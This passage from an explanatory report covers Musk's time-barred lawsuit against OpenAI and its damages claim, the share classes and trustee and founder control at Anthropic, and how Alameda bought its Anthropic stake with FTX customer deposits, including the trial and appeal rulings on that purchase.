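Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. He testified that his earlier suspicions were like thinking someone might steal your car, which is different from having it stolen. OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. It had publicly announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Musk kept paying its office rent for 18 months after that. The jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

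The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Musk had unclean hands. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Local News Matters reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the trust claim.

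The result shows how hard it is for a donor to decide when to sue if a charity changes in stages. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024 the harm was easier to argue, but the deadline for him to sue had passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim of this kind.

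### How $38 million became a claim for $134 billion

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their profits from the alleged wrong, a remedy called disgorgement. He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to him. Mediafax's *Musk renunță la acuzațiile de fraudă în procesul cu OpenAI*, which relays Bloomberg, puts the claim at up to $134 billion. SFist gives a range of $79 billion to $134 billion, and most headlines used the higher figure.

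Others, including Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), reported $150 billion. The higher figure may be a round number or an update. OpenAI's value rose from about $500 billion at the October 2025 restructuring to $852 billion by the verdict, so a fixed percentage of it would have grown much larger. Since the case never reached the remedies phase, the judge endorsed neither figure.

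The estimate came from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk. Wazzan considered Musk's share of the donations before Musk left in 2018, the stake the founders had discussed giving him in 2017, his later stake in xAI and his nonfinancial contributions. Gonzalez Rogers thought the method reliable enough for jurors to hear but did not say she agreed with it.

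Wazzan's percentage looks very generous to Musk, who supplied about 29% of the donations OpenAI received by 2020. Musk's stake in xAI is weak evidence of how much credit he deserves for a different lab. Wazzan's range also leaves 25% to 50% for everyone else, including the researchers who built the models and the investors who paid for nearly all the computing power. Even if Musk had proved a breach, he might have had trouble defending anything close to $134 billion.

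### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party usually can't appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, so on 19 May Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the two failed claims, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reported that by August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

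An appeal would probably not settle what OpenAI owed its donors. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, written by law academics, predicts that the Ninth Circuit will stick to a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position would have understood the change. The jury's verdict was advisory, and Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would have to overturn the judge's own finding, and appeals courts seldom disturb a trial judge's findings of fact. If he succeeded, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that it was breached.

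The remaining claims in Oakland are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk, including over what it calls his "sham bid" for its assets.

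NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate. In a separate case unrelated to Musk's donations, his companies are suing OpenAI in Texas over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's products. That trial is due to start on 15 March 2027.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had authority over all the charity's assets. They could threaten to challenge the restructuring before it happened, without having to prove that Musk's gifts carried a condition. In October 2025 California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's sent a letter saying she did not object.

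In return, the nonprofit kept its power over the company's board and its safety committee. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes and promised California it would stay in the state.

These terms are much more than Musk won. He had asked for OpenAI to become a nonprofit research organisation again and for Altman and Brockman to lose their posts. His suit may have helped the attorneys general by keeping the issue public and by bringing out the judge's concerns two months before OpenAI dropped its original plan. But the terms were a compromise, since neither attorney general stopped the nonprofit from giving up its claim on profits above the old caps, and most of its directors still sit on both boards.

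The officials' consent did not decide Musk's case. California's memorandum states that it has "no impact on any other case", and Gonzalez Rogers kept both documents from the jury because nobody from either office would be there for cross-examination. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that she seemed reluctant to undo what the officials had agreed. Donors can send evidence to an attorney general, but they cannot make the office act or enforce the terms it negotiates.

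### What to write into a gift agreement

A donor who wants more than an attorney general's protection needs a signed contract before the first payment. Each of these terms would have dealt with a weakness in Musk's case:

| Term | Weakness in Musk's case |
|---|---|
| A specific condition, such as that the nonprofit must keep voting control and own the lab's models | He relied on emails and conversations to prove a condition |
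| A statement that the donor, or a named charity, may enforce the condition in court | His standing was uncertain |
| Written notice before the lab moves staff or technology to another company or sells shares | The two sides disagreed about when he knew enough to sue |
| An agreement to pause the limitation period during talks | His claims expired |
| Payment in instalments, each after written confirmation that the lab is meeting the condition | He went on giving after Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, which was not a clear promise to keep it |
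| A fixed sum, or a share of any equity the nonprofit receives, that goes to another charity after a breach | His expert had to estimate what the gifts were worth |

The money should go to another charity rather than back to the donor, because a donor who can get a gift back may lose the tax deduction. The amount also needs to be more than the unspent part of the gift. OpenAI spent most of its early donations on salaries, so a right to what was left would soon have been worthless. Donors who give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on their recommendation, no longer own the money. The fund's sponsor should therefore sign the agreement too, and the agreement should give the donor a separate right to enforce it.

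Once a lab has announced a change in writing, the donor can hardly claim not to have known about it, and should object or sue promptly. Donors who privately propose or discuss a for-profit version of the lab should state in writing that the original condition still applies until both sides sign a new agreement.

A lab may refuse such terms, especially if other donors offer money without them. It may also have good reasons to refuse, since nobody in 2015 knew how much computing power OpenAI would need. A sensible agreement would let the lab make a change with the donor's approval, or with an independent charity's approval if the donor has died or founded a competitor. Terms about ownership are easier to enforce than a promise to develop AI safely, because a court can check who holds the votes but would struggle to decide whether a lab has been careful enough.

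## What Anthropic's first investors could and could not influence

Unlike OpenAI's donors, Anthropic's first investors received a stake in the company. But by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders and a small group of trustees held most of the formal power over it. The early investors had their best chance to shape the company in 2021, when it had no product and had not yet settled its governance structure.

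### The first round

Anthropic announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021. It named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed four others: Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and James McClave. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center had all previously funded AI safety work.

The company planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power and on prototypes of steerable, reliable AI systems. It was hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff. Although Dario Amodei spoke of eventually deploying such systems, the announcement mentioned no product for sale. It also set no limit on the size of the company's models. Tallinn reportedly did not expect to make a profit, and already worried that a new lab would add to the competition.

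Reported valuations differ. NDTV Profit cites a figure of $461 million from the data company PitchBook, while Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper, gives $623 million. The new cash alone does not explain the gap, because subtracting it from $623 million leaves about $498 million.

The likeliest explanation is that the two figures count different numbers of shares. Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private company shares, puts the Series A price at $2.57 a share. At that price:

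$623 million ÷ $2.57 = about 242 million shares

$461 million ÷ $2.57 = about 179 million shares

Forge estimates valuations from a company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out its classes of shares. Such an estimate can include shares set aside for staff but not yet issued. If PitchBook counted only issued shares, that would explain the missing 63 million. There was a proportionally similar gap when Anthropic listed. Its market value at the end of the first day was about $1.3 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion including all the shares it might still have to issue, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*.

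The higher figure better reflects the share of the company that the investors bought. It is almost exactly five times the money raised, so they bought a fifth of the company, and investors usually negotiate such percentages with the staff's future shares counted in the total.

Tallinn has not said how much of that fifth was his. Ámbito, an Argentine newspaper, reported that he paid $60 million over the first two rounds and held 1.15% of the company in May 2026. At Forge's prices, those numbers would fit a purchase of about $45 million in the Series A, or roughly 7% of Anthropic at the time. This rough estimate assumes that he bought in no other round and has sold nothing.

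### The second round

Anthropic named six investors in its $580 million Series B of 2022. Three were Sam Bankman-Fried and his two colleagues. The other three were Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, all of whom had also invested the year before.

Forge Global gives a much larger Series B of $981.5 million and adds Google's venture arm to the list of buyers. It dates the round to February 2023, so its total probably includes shares that Google bought at the same price after the original announcement. That price was $11.23 a share, more than four times what the first investors had paid.

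In the Series B announcement, Daniela Amodei said Anthropic was now working on "the culture and governance" it would need as it grew. The first investors had therefore invested before the company decided on its long-term governance, when they could still have asked for their own terms.

### What the shares came with

The Series A investors bought preferred shares on ordinary financial terms. Forge lists a standard preference of $2.57 a share and one-for-one conversion into common shares. The shares also carried a 6% non-cumulative dividend, so investors had no later claim to any dividend the board chose not to pay.

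Every later round in Forge's table has the same terms, so the first investors got no better protection than later investors. These terms protect an investor's money but give no say over which models the company trains or when it releases them.

The investors' percentage of Anthropic fell with each new funding round. In 2025 Tallinn told Äripäev that several rounds since the Series A had heavily diluted the holding of Metaplanet, his investment firm. According to Forge's figures, the Series A consisted of 48.6 million shares, and the price and valuation of the May 2026 round imply a total of about 1.64 billion. The Series A shares had therefore gone from a fifth of Anthropic to about 3%. Even if all the first investors had voted together, they could not have carried a vote on their own.

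Early investors do have one legal right that bears on the mission. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. At a private company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. On Ámbito's figure, Tallinn's stake alone would have been below that threshold by 2026. At a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, so the stock market listing made this right easier for early investors to use. The right is still weak, because Delaware courts generally accept directors' decisions if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and acted within reason.

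### The director Tallinn wanted

The investor who leads a round can often get a seat on the board. Spark Capital, the first venture capital firm to lead an Anthropic round, got a seat for its partner Yasmin Razavi when it led the $450 million Series C in May 2023, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. She was still a director when the company listed, and VCCircle describes her as the only investor on the board.

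Tallinn had chosen not to take a board seat two years earlier. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy because, he told Semafor, he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. His appointment is the clearest example of an early investor asking Anthropic for something and getting it.

It is less clear that Tallinn's request led the founders to choose Muehlhauser. They might well have chosen him anyway, because he worked for a grantmaker that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded and that Moskovitz funded. Those ties probably made it easier for him to raise concerns in private, but they also made him less independent of the people he was supposed to oversee. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he changed any decision.

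The evidence that Tallinn became a board observer is poor. When Hsu interviewed Tallinn in April 2026, Hsu mentioned an AI system's estimate of Tallinn's stake, warned that it could be totally wrong, and added that he thought Tallinn had "a permanent observer seat". Tallinn neither confirmed nor denied it. The New York Times reported that Moskovitz was an observer, and the claim about Tallinn may have come from confusing the two men.

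### Power moves to the trustees

At the close of the Series C, Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T, the special shares through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. The number of directors the Trust could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

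The Trust does some of what Tallinn hoped Muehlhauser would do, since it can appoint directors who do not answer to investors. But the early backers do not direct it, and it covers much more than the danger that worried them. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic stressed his background in law, governance and international affairs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the 2026 prospectus closely for thezvi, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

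It was also unclear at first whether the Trust could resist the stockholders. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would rise over time. They called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust.

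This weakness gave the early investors a little power, since their votes would count, but it gave much more to the larger investors who came later. A safety-motivated backer with a small stake would probably have been better off with a Trust that no shareholder could overrule, even though the backer would have had less influence.

### Power moves to the founders

The prospectus added a second special share before the 2026 listing. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, which relays a Reuters report, a company called Founder LLC holds this Class F share and with it a majority of the votes on shareholder proposals and in elections for the directors the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

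Power over Anthropic is now divided among five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders personally and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, 49.9% of general votes in all |
| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Little or none |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
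| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |

Each founder also owns Class A shares worth about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. Adding these to the Class F share gives the seven about 61%:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

The founders do not all need to agree to use the special share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how it votes. Tallinn told Hsu that the founders had been fairly equal from the start and that Anthropic was probably run more by consensus than its rivals. An investor who wants to change the company's course through this share therefore has to persuade at least four founders, and a friendship with Dario Amodei helps with only one of them.

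The founders' and the Trust's power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The structure also limits commercial investors. Amazon and Google together own about 28.4% of the company, VCCircle reports, but their Class N shares give them almost no formal say. They can still put pressure on Anthropic because it needs their computing power.

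The founders and the Trust can also check each other. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trustees if enough employees support them, and the Trust will largely run the company once enough founders have left. At that point the Class F share will disappear and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Outside investors would then find it hard to replace many directors quickly, even with a majority of the votes for the seats open to them.

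### Decisions that tested the investors' influence

When Anthropic declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, Tallinn was disappointed in it and in the other labs he had funded. The company told Semafor it was helpful that people were beginning to debate ways to make AI development safer. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance between privately being concerned and then publicly trying to avoid any steps" to deal with the danger.

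This is the clearest test of Tallinn's influence, because his wishes were public and the company refused. It was also a demanding test, since a lab that signed would have had to stop its most important work while its competitors continued, or else look dishonest. Tallinn told Hsu that the organisers chose a short deadline partly to show that no pause was feasible without government intervention. Anthropic's refusal shows that its first lead investor could not win a large concession, though he might still have won smaller ones.

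Tallinn said "Plan A failed" in the same interview with Semafor. Plan A was his whole strategy of steering AI by investing in it, and he had spent more than $100 million on it across more than 100 start-ups. He complained that the technology was moving so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer control it.

Three years later, Anthropic held back its Mythos model. He approved of the decision but said he had played no direct part in it, and that stakeholders had "less and less voice" as the board grew. His years of conversations with the founders may have had some indirect effect, but he didn't claim any. His answer is more believable because he could easily have taken credit for a good decision.

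The board's makeup fits his account. Its newer members are mostly experienced executives. Anthropic introduced Chris Liddell, who joined in February 2026, as a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who had also worked in the White House. He and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when the company filed its prospectus. They may be good at overseeing risk, but neither was an early investor's candidate for the board.

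Tallinn has also moved more of his effort outside the labs. He told Hsu that he first supported a few small research groups, later tried to persuade legislators, and now wants to build public demand for rules. He would have had less reason to seek outside pressure if he had found it easy to change decisions at Anthropic.

### Whether choosing the founders was enough

A defender of the early investors could accept all of this and still argue that their most important decision was whom to fund, and that an investor who picks founders who have good judgement does not need to vote on their later decisions. Anthropic's structure strengthens this argument, because the people who received the money in 2021 are still in charge and no outside shareholder, including Amazon and Google, can remove them.

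There is some evidence that the founders are unusual. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, another Reuters report, notes that they have stayed together for five years and pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The company warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Founders would have little reason to design a company this way if they cared only about the share price, though they might do so to keep control.

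Tallinn funded a group of seven people that had already formed, so he did not choose the founders. If venture capitalists would have funded the same people on the same terms, his choice made no difference to who runs Anthropic today. The argument that early backers had influence is stronger if they affected the terms. A commercial lead investor might have asked for a board seat in 2021, a veto over later changes to the charter or a quicker move into selling products. Investors who asked for less would have left the founders free to build the structure they have now.

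The Series C counts against this version of the argument. Spark, an ordinary venture capital firm, led that round, and Anthropic created the Trust's special shares when the round closed. At least one commercial investor was therefore willing to put money into a company whose trustees would eventually choose most of the board. Defenders of the argument can answer that Anthropic was in a stronger position by 2023, after two years of research and more than half a billion dollars in funding, and could not have gotten the same terms at the start.

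Documents from 2021 could help settle how much credit the early investors deserve for Anthropic's governance structure. The most useful would be other investors' offers, showing what control they wanted, and the founders' reasons for rejecting them. Early drafts of the charter would show whether the founders had planned something like the Trust before they took Tallinn's money, and whether any backer asked for it. If the rejected offers would have left the founders just as free, the early investors deserve little credit.

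Later records could show whether the founders' freedom has been useful for safety. The best evidence would be a costly precaution that the founders took despite opposition from large shareholders, ideally documented in minutes or messages from the time. A precaution that investors also wanted would be much weaker evidence, since an ordinary company might have taken it too.

Even founders who can ignore their shareholders have to deal with their competitors. Tallinn told Hsu that until recently the AI companies had not had "much free will", because each had to release its best model as quickly as possible to keep up. The Class F share prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to hurry, but OpenAI or Google could still release a better model first.

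## How Alameda came to own a share of Anthropic

Alameda Research supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million Series B, or 86% of the round. That was far more than either Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz put into the company, and both of them invested their own money. At Sam Bankman-Fried's criminal trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Alameda's investment came from money that customers of the FTX exchange had deposited there for trading.

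Press accounts differ on whether Bankman-Fried, FTX or Alameda bought the shares. Alameda owned them, but Bankman-Fried almost certainly decided to buy them. Judge Barrington Parker wrote in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the appeals court opinion that upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, that he controlled and partly owned both companies. He stepped down as Alameda's chief executive in 2021. But Caroline Ellison, who ran the firm after him, testified that he still made most of the billion-dollar decisions, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*.

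### Date, price and size

The best-supported date for the purchase is April 2022. Prosecutors gave that month in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter to the trial judge, and Anthropic announced the round the same month. Rajesh's Reuters report, *Anthropic envisage une liste de fonds souverains pour acquérir la participation*, puts the investment in 2021. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* gives late 2021, though it also dates the announcement to April 2022.

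The two sides may have agreed on the deal, or Alameda may have paid some of the money, months before the announcement. They were in touch by then. Bankman-Fried recalls speaking to Dario Amodei not long after Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020, while FTX was still based in Hong Kong.

Alameda paid $11.2261 a share:

$500 million ÷ $11.2261 = about 44.5 million shares

Reports that it owned 13.5% of Anthropic and reports that it owned 8% are both roughly right, but for different dates. The stake was about 13.56% at first and 7.84% by January 2024. Alameda had not sold any shares in between. Dividing its holding by each percentage shows what changed:

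44.5 million ÷ 13.56% = about 328 million Anthropic shares in all

44.5 million ÷ 7.84% = about 568 million Anthropic shares in all

Anthropic had added about 240 million shares in later funding deals, which diluted Alameda's stake.

Even the 13.56% may already reflect some dilution. Forge Global's figures imply that Anthropic had about 242 million shares after the Series A. The $580 million that Anthropic announced in April 2022 would add about 52 million shares at the Series B price, leaving Alameda with about 15%. Its share falls to 13.5% only with the rest of Forge's larger Series B total added, which probably includes Google's later purchase. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may also have set aside more shares for its staff during that time.

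### A lead investor without a board seat

Bankman-Fried got no board seat for leading the Series B, although Spark Capital got one for leading the smaller Series C. Amodei later said that he saw enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and sell him non-voting shares. He said this after the fraud had become public, when having been wary reflected well on him, so a 2022 document setting out his reasons would be stronger evidence. Still, the lack of a board seat is consistent with his account.

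Amodei may have doubted Bankman-Fried's judgement or character, but Anthropic still took most of the money in its second funding round from him. His shares were non-voting, which protected the company from his influence, but it still depended on his money and was associated with him.

The arrangement made things simpler when FTX failed seven months later, because Anthropic had no FTX director to remove. The FTX estate, which sold the shares in 2024, had no say in how the lab was run.

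### Why Bankman-Fried bought

In a phone call from prison shortly before Anthropic's listing, Bankman-Fried said he and his colleagues had wanted AI companies to be responsible, and Anthropic seemed far more committed to this than the other major companies. HeadTopics reports that he had worried about AI escaping human control long before it became a major topic in American politics. Amodei moved in the same effective altruist circles, and Bankman-Fried already knew several people who knew him. Bankman-Fried found Amodei intelligent, dedicated and very knowledgeable.

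His explanation is plausible, but he gave it four years after the purchase, while he was trying to overturn his conviction. He had asked the Supreme Court to hear his case that September, and his petition cited the Anthropic investment. He benefits if people see the purchase as both well meant and shrewd.

In 2023 Bankman-Fried's lawyers described the Anthropic investment as good business. Blockworks reports that they wanted to use Anthropic's rise in value to show that Alameda's investment strategy worked. Alameda was also investing in companies unrelated to AI safety. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried was willing to take large risks and that he approved $3 billion of venture investments even though her analysis showed a serious financial danger to Alameda.

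Bankman-Fried could have wanted both profit and safety, since someone who earns money to give it away can seek the highest possible return and still prefer to earn it from a careful AI lab. His concern about AI probably helps explain why he chose Anthropic, and his taste for risk helps explain why he spent so much on a company with no product. Messages from the time could show whether profit or safety mattered more to him, especially if he offered to accept a worse price in return for a safety commitment.

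Whatever Sam Bankman-Fried's reasons for investing in Anthropic, FTX's customers had no say in the decision. They had opened accounts to trade cryptocurrency, and most had probably never heard of Anthropic.

### How customer deposits reached Alameda

A customer who deposited $1,000 at FTX saw a balance of $1,000, but that balance only recorded what FTX owed the customer, and the cash could be somewhere else. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary, held one of the accounts involved, and Alameda had an agreement to process payments for FTX.

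Alameda could also take money out of the exchange. It was FTX's main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can trade easily. Market makers often need credit, but Wang said that he and Bankman-Fried had gone much further by secretly writing "special privileges" into FTX's code. These let Alameda withdraw as much as it liked and gave it a $65 billion credit line. Parker puts Alameda's net worth at the end of 2021 at a little over $40 billion, less than the credit line.

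Whichever way the money moved, Alameda's debt to FTX grew when Alameda spent it, but customers' balances looked the same. Customers could not see the shortage as long as only a few of them tried to withdraw their money at the same time.

Alameda may have needed customers' deposits because its own wealth was hard to spend. Most of its assets were cryptocurrency, including coins tied to FTX, and selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth could have driven down the price. The deposits gave it money it could use without selling its cryptocurrency.

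Bankman-Fried had publicly promised that FTX kept customers' money safe and did not invest it. Under the exchange's terms of service, customers still owned the digital assets in their accounts, according to *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing by FTX customers in the bankruptcy case. So customers had not lent their money to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried intended to return it.

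### Tracing the $500 million

The trial evidence about Anthropic came mainly from Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame. He and a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group traced deposits through the accounts of Bankman-Fried's companies. On 18 October 2023, prosecutors showed jurors dozens of his flowcharts and asked him about several large investments, including Anthropic, the cryptocurrency miner Genesis Digital Assets and the investment firm K5. According to DL News, he said the money "must have come from customer funds."

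Money in a bank account is not labelled, so tracing it often depends on subtraction:

least customer money in a payment = payment − the payer's own available money

For example, if a firm has $100 million of its own and $600 million of its customers' money in one account and pays out $500 million, at least $400 million of that must be customers' money. If the firm has no money of its own, the entire payout comes from customers' money. Easton's words suggest that he reached his conclusion similarly, by ruling out other sources.

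His wider analysis supports it, because he found that FTX had been short of customer money since at least 2021. At the worst point, customers had more than $11 billion on deposit, while FTX had only $2 billion on hand. FTX was therefore already short even if Alameda paid for the Anthropic shares in late 2021 rather than April 2022.

The managers who took over after the bankruptcy reached the same view about the group's investments in general. Kavuri and colleagues quote an earlier filing in which the managers described the investments as "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds". This admission is useful evidence because it went against the managers' interests. They wanted to sell the shares for the benefit of all creditors, and customers could use it to argue that the shares belonged to them alone.

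The same customers said that Bankman-Fried had admitted in his trial testimony that $500 million of deposits went to Anthropic. That is their lawyers' summary, and it is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's paraphrase of his testimony, which was that he "did not take customer funds". Easton's tracing is stronger evidence. The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, but it did not have to decide where the money for any single investment came from, so the verdict is not a separate finding about Anthropic.

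### Why Judge Kaplan kept out the later value

By the time of the trial, Anthropic was trying to raise money from Amazon, Google and others at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. News reports suggested that Alameda's stake might help repay FTX's customers. Prosecutors worried that jurors would decide nobody had really lost anything, and on 8 October 2023 they asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude evidence of the shares' current value.

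Kaplan had ruled in June that it did not matter legally whether Bankman-Fried intended to repay the money. Prosecutors argued that the defence could only use Anthropic's new valuation to revive the argument about repayment. They also called the valuation speculative because it depended on guesses about future revenue. Investors had valued FTX itself at about $18 billion in 2021 and $32 billion in 2022, and its shares were now worthless. If the defence could discuss Anthropic's valuation, jurors might also have to hear evidence about every other asset in the bankruptcy and how much customers would get back.

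Bankman-Fried's lawyers replied that prosecutors had raised the subject themselves. Ellison had testified about Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk and his use of expected value, which is the average of a bet's possible results, weighted by their probability. The lawyers said jurors who heard that his investments were reckless should also hear that one of them had done very well.

This was partly fair, but the argument was weak even as a defence of his investing, because one large gain does not show that a strategy was sound. Most of the gain also came after FTX collapsed. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after the collapse and set off a rush to invest in AI, which Bankman-Fried could not have been counting on when he used the deposits.

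The stake would not have saved the exchange. When FTX failed, the gap in customer accounts was about $8 billion, and the Anthropic shares, valued at the $500 million Alameda had paid for them, would have covered only about 6% of it. Shares in a private company also take time to sell, and customers wanted their money that week.

CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* reported that Kaplan granted the prosecutors' request on 16 October. He reasoned that the crime was misappropriation, the use of someone else's property without permission, so anything that happened afterward was irrelevant. He later compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

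The order let Bankman-Fried give his own account, but he could not use Anthropic's 2023 valuation to suggest that later events had proved him right. He told jurors he believed that Alameda owned about $10 billion more than it owed and that customers could therefore be repaid.

### Why the appeals court agreed

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan's rulings had kept him from telling the complete story. He said FTX had enough assets to cover its debts and ran short of cash only because so many customers withdrew money at once. White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that Anthropic was the best example for this argument, because its shares became very valuable and helped repay customers.

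The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected it on 12 June 2026. The judges relied heavily on *Kousisis v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, after the trial. Under that ruling, a person commits fraud by telling an important lie to get someone's money or property, even without intending to leave the victim poorer. For example, a seller who lies to win a contract can be guilty even if the buyer gets something worth the full price.

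Parker applied the same principle to FTX. The law covers taking someone's money temporarily as well as permanently, so Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their deposits to Alameda, however strongly he believed he would return the money. On this reasoning, the fraud was complete before Alameda used any of those deposits to buy Anthropic shares, and the success of that investment could not undo it.

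Bankman-Fried also argued that many customers had used FTX for margin trading, which involves borrowing and lending, and so had agreed to give up their assets temporarily. The court answered that only some customers had chosen margin trading, and that none had agreed to let FTX send their money to Alameda under false pretences.

Bankman-Fried's strongest complaint on appeal was that the trial court let prosecutors suggest that customers' money was gone for good, but did not let him show that it might come back. The judges held that even if prosecutors had gone too far, which they did not decide, the evidence against him was too strong for this to have changed the verdict. They upheld his 25-year sentence and an order to forfeit about $11 billion. His petition to the Supreme Court, which raises the same complaint, has little chance of success.

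### The shares of Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh

Alameda held 44.5 million shares in Anthropic, and others in Bankman-Fried's circle also invested. The company named Ellison and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, as investors in the Series B. Both later pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried.

In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic reported that it had bought 4,453,900 forfeited Series B shares from the US government in 2025 and resold them for about $627 million. Forfeiture is the legal process by which the government takes property connected to a crime. The original price of the shares was a round number:

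4,453,900 × $11.2261 = about $50 million

That is a tenth of what Alameda paid. It also leaves room for the round's other named investors:

| Buyer | Approximate amount | Approximate shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda | $500 million | 44.5 million |
| Original owners of the forfeited shares, probably Ellison and Singh | $50 million | 4.5 million |
| Tallinn, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research | $30 million | 2.7 million |
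| Total announced in April 2022 | $580 million | 51.7 million |

The link to Ellison and Singh is a strong inference, not an established fact. The shares came from the right round, and the government had a criminal case against both. Alameda's shares went to the FTX estate, and nothing suggests the government had reason to take shares from the other three investors. But some of the forfeited shares could have belonged to Bankman-Fried personally, since Anthropic's announcement named him and not Alameda. It is also unclear how Ellison and Singh divided the $50 million. A court order listing the forfeited shares by owner would resolve both questions.

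Customers' money may have paid for these shares too. Alameda lent money to Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives, and Bankman-Fried conceded that he had not told the lawyers who drew up the loans that the money came from customers. Singh testified that he had signed blank cheques that helped hide the use of customer money for political donations, so a payment in his name did not always come from his own savings. Forfeiture alone does not prove that the $50 million came from customer deposits, because a court can also order a convicted person to forfeit other property when the proceeds of the crime are gone.

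## How the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares

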